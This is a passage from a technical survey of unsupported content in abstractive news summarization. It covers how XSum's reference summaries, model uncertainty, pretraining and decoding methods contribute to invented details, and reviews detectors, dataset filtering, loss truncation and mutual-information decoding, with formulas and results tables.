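Just over half of the 862 additions were true. For example, an article about asylum quotas mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". In another case, BART invented the name "Waverley" for a café.

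This share is far above the 10% that Maynez and colleagues found for their best system, but the two figures measure different things. If a summary has two additions, each with a 51% chance of being true, both are true only about a quarter of the time. Checking entities also misses invented events that involve correctly named people. BART was also a stronger model, and the two studies do not show how much of the difference that explains.

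Meng Cao and colleagues then built a detector to separate true additions from false ones. It calculates two probabilities for an entity $e$, which consists of the words or word pieces $e_1,\dots,e_n$:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_1(e_t\mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1},c)$$

$$p_{\text{post}}(e)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_2(e_t\mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1},c,D)$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the summary and $D$ is the document. $P_1$ comes from a BART model that fills the gap left by the entity without access to the document. $P_2$ comes from a BART model trained on XSum to fill the same kind of gap given the document.

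A model that has learned who Mr Juncker is can easily predict his title from an article about his speech to the European Parliament. An article that never names the café gives no reason to predict "Waverley", so the name remains improbable even with the document. False additions therefore tend to have a low probability both with and without the document, while true additions and supported entities mostly have a high probability with it.

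The detector uses both probabilities, plus whether the entity appears in the document. It finds the 20 labeled entities with the most similar values and takes the majority label. It classified entities as true or false with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for checking only whether the entity appeared in the document. But about 85% of the entities in the dataset were true, so a detector that labeled every entity true would match that figure.

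Most of the useful information came from the probability calculated with the document. Removing it cut the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82 to 70, while removing the probability calculated without the document cut the score only to 80. The detector also had trouble with the distinction it was built to make. When sorting entities into supported, true additions and false additions, it found only 56% of the false additions, and 39% of the entities it labeled true additions were something else.

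The researchers also trained a summarizer with a penalty for reproducing entities in the reference summaries that the detector classified as false. With the stronger of two penalties, the share of entities classified as true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. Using the same detector for training and scoring inflates this improvement, but two separate faithfulness metrics also rose, one from 25.9 to 27.3 and the other from 34.6 to 40.8. The summaries reworded their articles about as much as before, and ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 43.0.

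Many of the true additions seem to have come from XSum itself. The XSum-trained model gave many of them a high probability, while a second model, trained on CNN/DailyMail, gave them a low one. Entities with a large gap between the two probabilities appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum documents and 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail documents.

### Tracing additions to known facts

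Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) found in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* that 59.9% of the place names in XSum's reference summaries do not appear in the article. They could reach 31.6% of these missing places in Wikidata, a public database of facts, by following a single fact from something the article mentions. Following chains of two or three facts added almost nothing.

One article reports a fire at a factory in Wimblington but never names the county. The BBC's summary sentence places the fire in Cambridgeshire, and Wikidata links Wimblington to that county. A fine-tuned summarizer wrote "Oxfordshire". An annotator who checks only the article would mark both counties as unsupported, even though Cambridgeshire helps the reader and Oxfordshire is misleading.

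Dong and colleagues used such links to correct summaries. Their system removes the entities from a finished summary, and a language model with a memory of Wikidata facts fills the gaps. Among entities missing from the article, the share that matched the reference rose from 68.7% to 73.4% for places but fell from 66.8% to 50.1% for organizations, perhaps because Wikidata has fewer useful links for organizations. Annotators who compared entities before and after correction preferred the new one in 26.7% of judgments and the old one in 22.3%, and judged both wrong in another 31.3%.

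The corrected summaries scored slightly lower on two measures of agreement with the article. One score fell just as much when a model without the fact memory made the corrections, so outside facts cannot fully explain the drop. Still, a metric that compares a summary only with its article cannot score the change from Oxfordshire to Cambridgeshire as an improvement unless it can infer the county from the village.

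### Why the choice matters more for better-informed models

A model with more parametric knowledge (facts absorbed in training) should get more of its additions right. If a share $u$ of its summaries contains additions, and the additions are true in a share $t$ of those summaries, the strict error rate, which counts all additions, is $u$. The tolerant rate, which counts only false ones, is $u(1-t)$. The two rates are close when $t$ is 10%, but they can rank systems differently when $t$ is high. Suppose one system adds material to 10% of its summaries and 90% of those are true, while another adds material to 5% and 20% of those are true. The second system has the lower strict rate (5% against 10%), but the first has the lower tolerant rate (1% against 4%).

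FaithBench, a later set of annotated summaries written by instruction-tuned models, separates harmful errors from "benign" additions, which are unsupported by the source but acceptable to readers. The clearest case so far of a strict check penalizing useful context comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which found that human-written news reports on scientific papers scored below the summaries of all five models tested when automatic checkers could use only the paper. The reports' scores recovered when the checkers could also use outside evidence.

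The tolerant standard is hard to apply automatically because an evaluator has to check a summary against both the document and facts about the world. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from summaries that were already faithful and true. The researchers left some unchanged, added a correct description of an entity to others, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast", and added a wrong description to the rest. Evaluators had to sort 1,336 summaries into these three groups.

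GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an F1 score of 0.46 when simply asked to judge, compared with 0.32 for random answers. Its score rose only to 0.50 when it could look up evidence in the document and then in a knowledge base. The detector by Meng Cao and colleagues also scored 0.32, although it was designed to judge single entities, not whole descriptions. Qi and colleagues attribute the evaluators' weakness mainly to true additions, for which a model's own knowledge biases its judgment of what the document supports. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

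It therefore makes sense for annotators to record support and truth separately. Users can then apply either standard, whereas they cannot recover the tolerant rate from a single "inconsistent" label. People who request summaries from instruction-tuned models can also choose a standard in advance. Liu and colleagues told the models to define unavoidable technical terms when summarizing the scientific papers, but prohibited outside information for their other four datasets.

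### When the document itself is wrong

A faithful summary repeats any mistakes in its document, but neither Maynez and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues could measure how often this happens. Maynez and colleagues counted every faithful summary as factual without checking it, and told annotators to mark a summary as not factual if it contradicted its article. A summary that corrected a mistake in the article would have counted as both unfaithful and not factual. Qi and colleagues assumed that their news articles were correct.

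Suppose the article about the fire had wrongly placed Wimblington in Oxfordshire. Under the strict standard, a summary that names the county must say Oxfordshire, and the correct county, Cambridgeshire, counts as an error. This suits a fact-checker or a lawyer, who needs to know what the document says, mistakes included, but other readers may believe the mistake.

The tolerant standard gives no simple answer, because Maynez and colleagues require a summary to be true to both the document and background knowledge, and here the two conflict. Instruction-tuned models sometimes replace, without comment, claims that contradict their parametric knowledge. Replacing the county this way would make the summary accurate about the fire but misrepresent the article. Leaving the county out avoids the conflict but omits a detail the reader may need.

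A summary can also attribute the claim by saying that the article places the fire in Oxfordshire. That is both faithful and true, since the article does say so. If the summarizer adds that Wimblington is actually in Cambridgeshire, the correction counts as unsupported content under the strict standard but is welcome under the tolerant one.

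## How much of the problem came from the training summaries?

Models may have learned to invent details in XSum summaries because the reference summaries they were trained on often include a name or date missing from the rest of the article. The journalist knew that detail, but a model trained to reproduce the reference has to guess it.

### How a reference summary rewards guessing

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives an example from Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines. The source sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling its first new system for personal computers in five years. The headline adds that businesses can get it "Thursday", a day the source does not mention.

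Suppose that among headlines for similar stories, 30% name Thursday, 40% name some other day and 30% name no day. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. So 70% of headlines sampled from a perfectly trained model will name a day, even though the model cannot determine which day is right. A better network would not solve this, because the loss rewards guessing.

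The loss also heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to unsupported words that appear in the references. It grows without limit as the probability of a reference word approaches zero, so a model that ruled out every unsupported word would have an infinite loss if a single reference contained such a word. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source. A standard model's average loss was 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the others, so the 35% accounted for about 47% of the total loss.

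XSum's references have the same flaw. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used software to find the names in reference summaries and checked whether any part of each name appeared in the article. This was true of 79% of the names in XSum's training references, compared with 96.5% for CNN/DailyMail. *mFACE* (2022) reports a similar problem in XL-Sum, a news dataset in 45 languages. In all but three languages, an entailment model classified fewer than half of the reference summaries in the training set as implied by their articles.

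The errors that models make fit this explanation. FRANK showed that the same pointer-generator erred far more often on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Goyal and Durrett (2021) classified errors by hand in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* and found that the kinds of error differ too. They classed 60% of BART's errors on XSum as extrinsic. Only 14% of the outputs they examined on CNN/DailyMail had errors, and most of those were intrinsic, caused by shortening or merging sentences. In one output, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in a hospital after a trip there.

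But XSum also requires much more rewording than CNN/DailyMail, so comparing the two datasets cannot show which difference caused the errors. To find out, researchers had to change the reference summaries and retrain the models.

### Planting and removing bad references

In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) ran the most direct test by planting errors in XSum. In about half of the training pairs where both the article and the reference mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the reference. They made three similar swaps with other places. The rarest, from Australia to France, affected 722 pairs, or 0.35% of the training data. A BART model trained on the altered data made all four substitutions in its summaries of new articles.

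Even rare false references can therefore cause false summaries. But the planted errors were unusually easy to learn because each place always had the same wrong replacement, while errors in real references vary more.

Ladhak and colleagues then removed naturally occurring errors from a dataset of New York Times articles. They retrained BART after each removal and counted the summaries that named a person the article did not mention:

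| Training pairs removed | Summaries with an unsupported person's name | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| 23,000 whose references had an unsupported person's name | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| 20,000 chosen by the new tracing method | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| 50,000 chosen by the new tracing method | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| 50,000 chosen by an older tracing method | 17.86% | 41.16 |

Removing the 23,000 pairs with unsupported names cut the error rate by 60% without lowering ROUGE. The last row shows that shrinking the dataset does not help by itself.

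The new tracing method starts from 20 summaries with invented names, each with a version corrected by hand. The researchers make two copies of the trained model, and briefly train one on the corrected summaries and the other on the faulty ones. They then score every pair in the original training data:

$$s = \ell_{\text{corrected}} - \ell_{\text{faulty}}$$

$\ell_{\text{corrected}}$ and $\ell_{\text{faulty}}$ are the pair's losses under the two copies. A high score means correcting the model made the pair harder to predict, which suggests the pair contributed to the error. A classifier trained on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring pairs then selects the pairs to remove.

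Nan and colleagues had earlier filtered XSum with a simpler rule. They deleted any reference sentence that contained a name absent from the article, and dropped the whole pair if no sentence was left. They ignored dates, times and numbers because people write these in too many ways to match reliably. The rule removed 34% of XSum's training pairs but only 0.1% of CNN/DailyMail's.

Training BART on filtered XSum data raised the share of names in its summaries that also appeared in the article from 93.6% to 98.2%, cutting the share of unsupported names by 72%. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.6 to 45.4. For one article, the original model compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, which the article never mentioned. The model trained on filtered data wrote instead that the desire to drink coffee "may be encoded in our DNA".

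Nan and colleagues tested both models only on articles whose reference summaries had passed the filter. The result therefore doesn't show how often the models invented names on the other third of the test set, where the journalist had used a name from outside the article. The score also doesn't detect when a summary attaches a correct name to the wrong action.

Losing training pairs to filtering matters more when data is scarce. In *mFACE*, filtering by entailment cut the Scottish Gaelic training set from 1,313 pairs to 557. With larger datasets, filtering can be worth the lost data. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) reports that filtering several popular datasets with automatic consistency models improved the summarizers trained on them in nearly all aspects of quality.

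### Skipping suspicious examples and words

Kang and Hashimoto left the dataset intact and changed the training procedure. Because headlines with outside facts tend to have a high loss, they used the loss itself to decide which examples to skip. Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train the model normally at first, because early losses say little about which references are bad.
2. Use the last 10,000 examples to estimate the cut-off above which the worst share $c$ of losses lie.
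3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above the cut-off.

They justify this with a bound on the total variation distance $TV$ between the model's output and the references. This distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap:

$$TV^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}K + 2c + c^2$$

$K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the model and the references kept after truncation. Truncation can keep the bound finite, whereas the corresponding bound without truncation becomes infinite if even one reference has zero probability under the model. But the truncated bound is informative only if $2c + c^2$ is below 1, which requires $c$ to be less than about 0.41. On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6. This makes the right-hand side at least 1.56, above the maximum possible value of $TV^2$, so the support for the method on that dataset comes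 from the experiment.

In that experiment, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The average was 3.79 for loss truncation, 3.51 for a standard model using beam search (a common way to find a high-probability output) and 3.63 for the human headlines. But the model trained with loss truncation also generated many headlines for each article and chose at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. The workers did not rate truncation without this selection step, or a standard model with it, so the gain can't be credited to the training alone. The selection step also made the headlines much less varied, reducing a diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12, compared with 0.18 for beam search.

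Goyal and Durrett skipped individual words instead of whole examples. They first trained a detector that checks each grammatical link between two words in a summary, such as the link between a verb and its subject. If the article does not support a link, the detector marks both words as unsupported. They ran it over XSum's references and trained BART with this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P(w_t^{*}\mid w_1^{*},\dots,w_{t-1}^{*},D)$$

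The multiplier $m_t$ is 0 if the detector marks the reference word $w_t^{*}$ as unsupported and 1 otherwise. The model still learns from the rest of the sentence but is not rewarded for predicting the marked words.

| Training method | Words the detector marked | Summaries the detector marked | Average human score for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1% |
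| Skipping unsupported words | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5% |

The detector's scores overstate how well the new method works, because the same detector chose which words to skip. The human scores are better evidence, although they cover only 50 articles, with seven annotators each. They rose by nine points, but annotators still rejected the new method's summaries more than half the time.

Two features of the experiment may have limited the gain. First, about four in ten of the words the detector marked as unsupported had support, and it missed about one in six unsupported words. Second, all three models started from a version of BART that had already been trained on XSum's uncorrected references, and they were then trained on only 50,000 more examples. A model trained on cleaned references from the start might have done better.

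The main drawback was the need for hand annotation. Goyal and Durrett trained the detector on 2,000 summaries that Maynez and colleagues had marked by hand, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on XSum. Detectors trained on artificially corrupted summaries reached only 51% to 54%, close to guessing. Detectors trained on the hand-marked summaries did not work well on CNN/DailyMail, where the best one scored 55.9%.

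### When models learned to copy and when to invent

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) tracked how these behaviors develop. They saved BART and PEGASUS at ten points during fine-tuning, had each version summarize the same 800 articles, and used Goyal and Durrett's detectors to estimate the error rate. They expected the rate to fall as training continued.

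Both models copied heavily at first, probably a habit from pretraining. After only 10% of training on XSum, BART was rewording its articles about as much as the references do. Its abstractiveness then leveled off while its errors kept gradually increasing, so rewording can't explain the increase. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the model was learning the unsupported details in the references. In one reference, the model soon gave a high probability to "package", a word from the article, but only later learned to predict the unsupported word "Party".

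Stopping early would avoid some of these errors, but it would also lower BART's ROUGE-1 score, which rose from 41.9 at 10% of the way through training to 44.7 at the end. Part of that rise may come from matching unsupported details in the test references.

On CNN/DailyMail, errors instead rose when the models copied less and reworded more. The models never became as abstractive as the references. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the many references close to the article's wording were easy to learn and dominated training.

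These patterns led them to apply loss truncation to individual words. For the second half of training on XSum, they ignored the half of the words with the highest loss. The detector found fewer errors, while ROUGE and abstractiveness stayed about the same. Skipping whole summaries with a high loss did not help, probably because three or four wrong words barely change the average loss of a 20-word summary. Gigaword headlines are much shorter, which may be one reason Kang and Hashimoto had more success skipping whole examples.

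The loss is an imperfect guide to whether the article supports the summary, even for single words. One article called a rugby player only "Lam", while the reference summary described him as "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" and said that he had signed a two-year contract until 2018. The method correctly skipped "Jack", "two" and "until 2018". It also skipped the first part of "flanker", but kept the second part because the first made it easy to predict.

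### Errors that the references do not explain

Even the most effective cleaning of the references prevented only about 70% of invented names, and cleaning reduced other errors less. Intrinsic errors are the hardest to attribute to the references, because Maynez and colleagues found them in 7.4% of XSum's references but in 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries. If the models had only reproduced the references' errors, their rate should have been close to 7.4%, so more than half of their intrinsic errors need another explanation.

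Some of the excess could still come indirectly from the references. A model trained to supply a missing fact may fill the gap with a name or title from elsewhere in the article, which annotators would mark as an intrinsic error. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" could have arisen this way. But the model also mattered, because the Transformer that started from BERT produced unsupported content less often than the version without pretraining, although both trained on the same references. Maynez and colleagues attribute the intrinsic errors to poor understanding of the document as a whole.

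### References and instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model can summarize an XSum article without having been trained specifically to imitate XSum's references. If bad references were a major cause of unsupported content, such a model should do much better on XSum than a fine-tuned summarizer, and showing it XSum references should make it worse. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on both points.

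They had ten language models from 2022 and earlier summarize 100 articles from each dataset. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful. They tested all ten models with five example articles and their reference summaries in the prompt, and tested six of them, all versions of GPT-3, with only an instruction as well. The table shows the average faithfulness score, from 0 to 1:

| Writer of the summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
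|---|---|---|
| Original reference summaries | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3, with five references | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Instruct Davinci, with five references | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Instruct Davinci, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, was barely more faithful than PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail but scored 40 points higher on XSum, where the reference summaries were worst. Its scores on the two datasets were almost equal, whereas earlier models had shown a large gap between them.

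Adding five XSum references to the prompt then lowered its faithfulness score from 0.97 to 0.77, while five CNN/DailyMail references lowered it by only 0.01. This is strong evidence that reference summaries can make a model less faithful even when it isn't trained on them. It isn't conclusive, because the XSum examples also demonstrate a more condensed style, and rewording itself creates errors. The same examples raised the average coherence rating from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5, so a reader might have preferred the less faithful summaries.

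Instruction tuning mattered more than size. Without examples in the prompt, an instruction-tuned model with about 350 million parameters scored 0.88 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.81 on XSum, at least as high as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, which their experiment can't separate: better summaries in the tuning data, training on human preferences, and training on many different tasks. They also note that fine-tuned summarizers might do much better if trained on good reference summaries.

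Copying may explain part of the improvement. Instruct Davinci copied stretches of text from the article that averaged 12.1 words, compared with 2.1 in summaries that Zhang and colleagues commissioned from freelance writers. An early system trained on human preferences copied even more. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that it lifted whole sentences 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and was 95% accurate. Still, heavy rewording does not have to produce XSum's error rates. The freelancers' summaries scored 0.93 for faithfulness, although for XSum articles the writers had the advantage of seeing the BBC's opening sentence.

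Poor references also distorted the scoring. Across the systems tested on XSum, those with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful (rank correlation -0.27). When Zhang and colleagues calculated ROUGE-L against the freelancers' summaries instead, the correlation became positive. If ROUGE drops slightly after a dataset is cleaned, this may be partly because the model's summaries no longer include unsupported details that matched the test references.

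### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers still fine-tune general models, so the old problem could return in a new form. The concern now is usually training data with facts that are new to the model, whether or not a document supports them. In the best-known early experiment, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 to answer factual questions from memory. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples, and collected the most likely answer plus 16 random samples each time. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly.

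The model learned the unknown facts slowly, as BART had learned XSum's unsupported details late. Unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but they did a great deal of harm after 50 passes. Over that longer training, the test accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly. Removing the unknown facts from a mixed training set prevented most of the damage from long training.

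Later work confirms the effect and refines the explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) finds that the damage is greatest when every training example of one type of knowledge is new to the model, and that the errors spread to other tasks. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) adds that true training text is not enough. Models made fewer factual errors in long answers after training on text they had generated and judged to be true than after training on verified text from elsewhere.

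*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) suggests that learning new facts causes errors mainly because they interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. After learning that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about places with code names like "Loc_fcfb42" did not have this effect, even with many new facts. If the main problem were a general habit of guessing, like the one XSum's references taught, the code names should have caused errors too. Freezing some of the model's parameters reduced the errors when the model did not need to learn new facts. When it did, self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier predictions, protected the old facts.

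These experiments mostly test what a model recalls from memory, whereas a summarizer is given the document. They show that fine-tuning can still make a model less factually accurate, but they don't show that an instruction-tuned model fine-tuned on XSum-style references would start inventing details as BART did. The drop caused by including five XSum references in a prompt is more direct evidence for that, though it comes from a 2022 model.

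More recent summarization research deliberately uses unfaithful text as an example of what to avoid. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark unsupported passages in summaries by various language models. They then trained a model to avoid such passages, whereas Goyal and Durrett had only skipped them during training. All three training methods they tried improved faithfulness, and the most effective was unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of the marked words. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes planting errors in good summaries to teach small models to prefer the faithful version, and reports that planting them without careful control can make this training less effective.

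## How much came from the model and from rewording the source?

Many errors remained even after researchers cleaned the reference summaries. Researchers also looked for causes in how a decoder chooses words when the document contains little relevant information, and in the rewording that abstractive summarization requires.

### The decoder is also a language model

News sentences follow patterns, so a decoder can often predict the next word from the words it has already written, even without the document. A network that predicts words this way, with no document, is a language model. Maynez and colleagues argue that a decoder with too little information from the document behaves much like an ordinary language model and makes extrinsic errors.

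*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from XSum, in which an article reports the death of an Irish actor and calls him only Lally. One summary began "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, but the article contains neither a first name nor an age. Reports of deaths usually include both, so the sentence reads like a typical opening.

This explanation overlaps with the one about bad references. Training on references that include details missing from the source teaches a model to add details such as a person's age, and its tendency to write likely words determines which age it adds.

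### Unsupported words and uncertainty

If the account is right, unsupported words should appear where the model is uncertain about the next word. Researchers measure this uncertainty with entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{w}P(w\mid \text{prefix},D)\,\log P(w\mid \text{prefix},D)$$

The prefix is the part of the summary written so far, and $D$ is the document. Entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more words.

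Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, found that errors rose with entropy, as expected, in two related tasks, captioning images and describing tables. They checked the verbs in about 400 captions from each of four models. At the lowest entropy, at most 3% of the verbs did not fit the image, compared with 22% to 44% at the highest. For tables, they judged 99% of the sentences with the lowest average entropy faithful, compared with 41% of those with the highest.

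High entropy can also mean that several wordings would work equally well. To separate the two cases, Xiao and Wang trained five copies of each captioning model and measured how much the copies disagreed. Disagreement correlated more strongly with unsupported content than the average entropy within each copy did, but the correlation was still only 0.27 to 0.36.

They then penalized disagreement while generating descriptions of tables. A small penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. With twice the penalty, 80% were faithful and 73% were fluent. They judged only 100 sentences at each setting, so the five-point gain could be due to chance.

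van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked for the pattern in summarization. They ran two models over the 500 BBC reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. In one model, entropy averaged 3.1 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.4 at supported words. In the other, the figures were 4.2 and about 3.8. The later words of unsupported passages were about as predictable as supported words.

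But journalists, not models, wrote these passages. Any summarizer would be uncertain about a name or date missing from the article, so the result does not show that models start inventing details where they are uncertain. Bad reference summaries could also cause the uncertainty, as with the headlines that include a day missing from their sources.

### Subtracting the language model's preference

van der Poel and colleagues proposed a way to correct for common words during decoding, without retraining the summarizer. They score each candidate word $w$ as follows:

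$$\text{score}(w)=\log P(w\mid \text{prefix},D)-\lambda\log P(w\mid \text{prefix})$$

The second probability comes from a separate language model that does not see the document, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When $\lambda$ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the document, which is positive if the document makes the word more likely and negative if it makes the word less likely.

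In this invented example, a summary so far reads "The shop's owner, Mr". The article gives the owner's name as Okafor and also mentions a bicycle.

| Candidate | Probability with the document | Probability without it | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (common, not in the article) | 0.30 | 0.10 | **-1.20** | -0.05 | 1.10 |
| Okafor (rarer, in the article) | 0.20 | 0.001 | -1.61 | **1.84** | 5.30 |
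| bicycle (in the article, but makes no sense here) | 0.001 | 0.000001 | -6.91 | 0.00 | **6.91** |

With $\lambda$ at 0, which is ordinary decoding, the output is "Smith". At 0.5, it is "Okafor", because the document makes that name 200 times more likely and "Smith" only three times more likely. At 1, it is "bicycle", which the document makes 1,000 times more likely, though still very improbable.

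To limit such damage, van der Poel and colleagues apply the correction only when entropy exceeds a threshold. This selective version lowered ROUGE-L by 0.977%, compared with 3.13% when pure mutual information was used throughout.

The gain in faithfulness was small and uncertain. Scores from a detector trained for XSum rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for an unpretrained Transformer and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. Scores from FactCC, which was trained on CNN/DailyMail, fell for both models. Van der Poel and colleagues did not ask people to judge the summaries.

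Their own example, about a driver who killed a motorcyclist after drinking, shows mixed results. With the correction, BART changed "a man" to the more informative "a drink-driver". But the unpretrained model, which had correctly mentioned the death of one man, now wrote that the crash had "killed a couple".

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) compare each word's probability given the document with its probability given the document's topic. They report better faithfulness on XSum.

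### What pretraining changed

Pretraining improved faithfulness in the study by Maynez and colleagues. Of their two Transformers, the one that started from BERT had a share of faithful summaries about six percentage points higher, and it was the most faithful of the four systems. It also had the largest share of summaries that were unfaithful but true, at 7.8%, compared with 4.6% for the other Transformer.

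Maynez and colleagues suggest that pretraining made the model more confident in predicting words from the document and gave it background knowledge to use when it added information.

*FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether models confuse details within an article. The researchers gave each model the article and the reference summary up to a name or number, then compared the probability it assigned to the correct name or number with the probabilities it assigned to others from the same article. The model failed the test if a wrong name or number was more probable at any step.

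| Model | Failures on XSum | Failures on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 53.1% | 48.0% |
| BertSum | 40.1% | 33.4% |
| T5 | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| BART | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| PEGASUS | 22.4% | 28.3% |

All but the first model were pretrained. On XSum, some failures may be unavoidable because the correct name is not in the article. This can explain few of the failures on CNN/DailyMail, where nearly all names in the references appear in the articles. Even PEGASUS failed more than a quarter of the tests there, which points to a weakness in the models.

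Wu and colleagues also trained models to give the correct detail a higher probability than the alternatives by a set margin. In human evaluation, this reduced the targeted errors in T5's summaries by 17.5% on XSum and by 49.1% on CNN/DailyMail, which has cleaner reference summaries.

### When the document contradicts what the model has learned

Pretraining also gives a model more facts that a document might contradict. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, a 2023 language model, a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which was correct before the 2022 win.

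They proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the same model with and without the document and combines the results:

$$\text{score}(w)=(1+\alpha)\log P(w\mid \text{prefix},D)-\alpha\log P(w\mid \text{prefix})$$

Dividing the scores by $1+\alpha$ does not change which word scores highest, and it gives the mutual-information formula with $\lambda=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For summaries, Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so $\lambda$ is one-third. They apply the correction at every word.

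On XSum, the method raised the largest tested LLaMA model's score on FactKB, an automatic factuality metric, from 47.7 to 66.4, and its ROUGE-L score from 18.7 to 22.0. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 gained less on FactKB, rising from 29.8 to 35.0.

The difference was larger on questions about passages in which researchers had replaced the correct name with another. LLaMA's share of answers that matched the altered passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 already scored 73.0% and rose to 77.1%, but its training had included the original versions of these questions.

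Small instruction-tuned models still have this problem. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The models' answers scored 76.0 on the original passages and 56.9 on the altered ones. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on two sets of passages that contradict known facts, but lowered the average on ordinary passages by 2.1 points. In one case, it changed a correct answer of 111 to "two".

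Lee and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping an ordinary answer whenever its words appeared in the passage and correcting only the rest. This raised the two averages by 12.5 and 2.3 points. The check suits short answers that quote the passage, but it would reject many faithful summaries that use other words.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that these methods assume the document is right. When a model's own answer was correct and the passage was wrong, existing methods gave the correct answer less than 6% of the time. Their alternative, which compares the model's confidence with and without the passage, raised this to between 16% and 33%. Under the strict standard, however, a faithful summary repeats the document's mistake. They also object that the correction changes the probability of ending the text, so the output, including a summary,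 can stop too early or run on.

Larger models now follow a text that contradicts what they learned in training almost every time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even for the best-known third of the facts, so obscure facts do not explain the result.

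The rate of following the false sentence fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the conversation included the model's own earlier answer. Better-known facts were also harder to override. Instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt asked the five models to answer from their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time.

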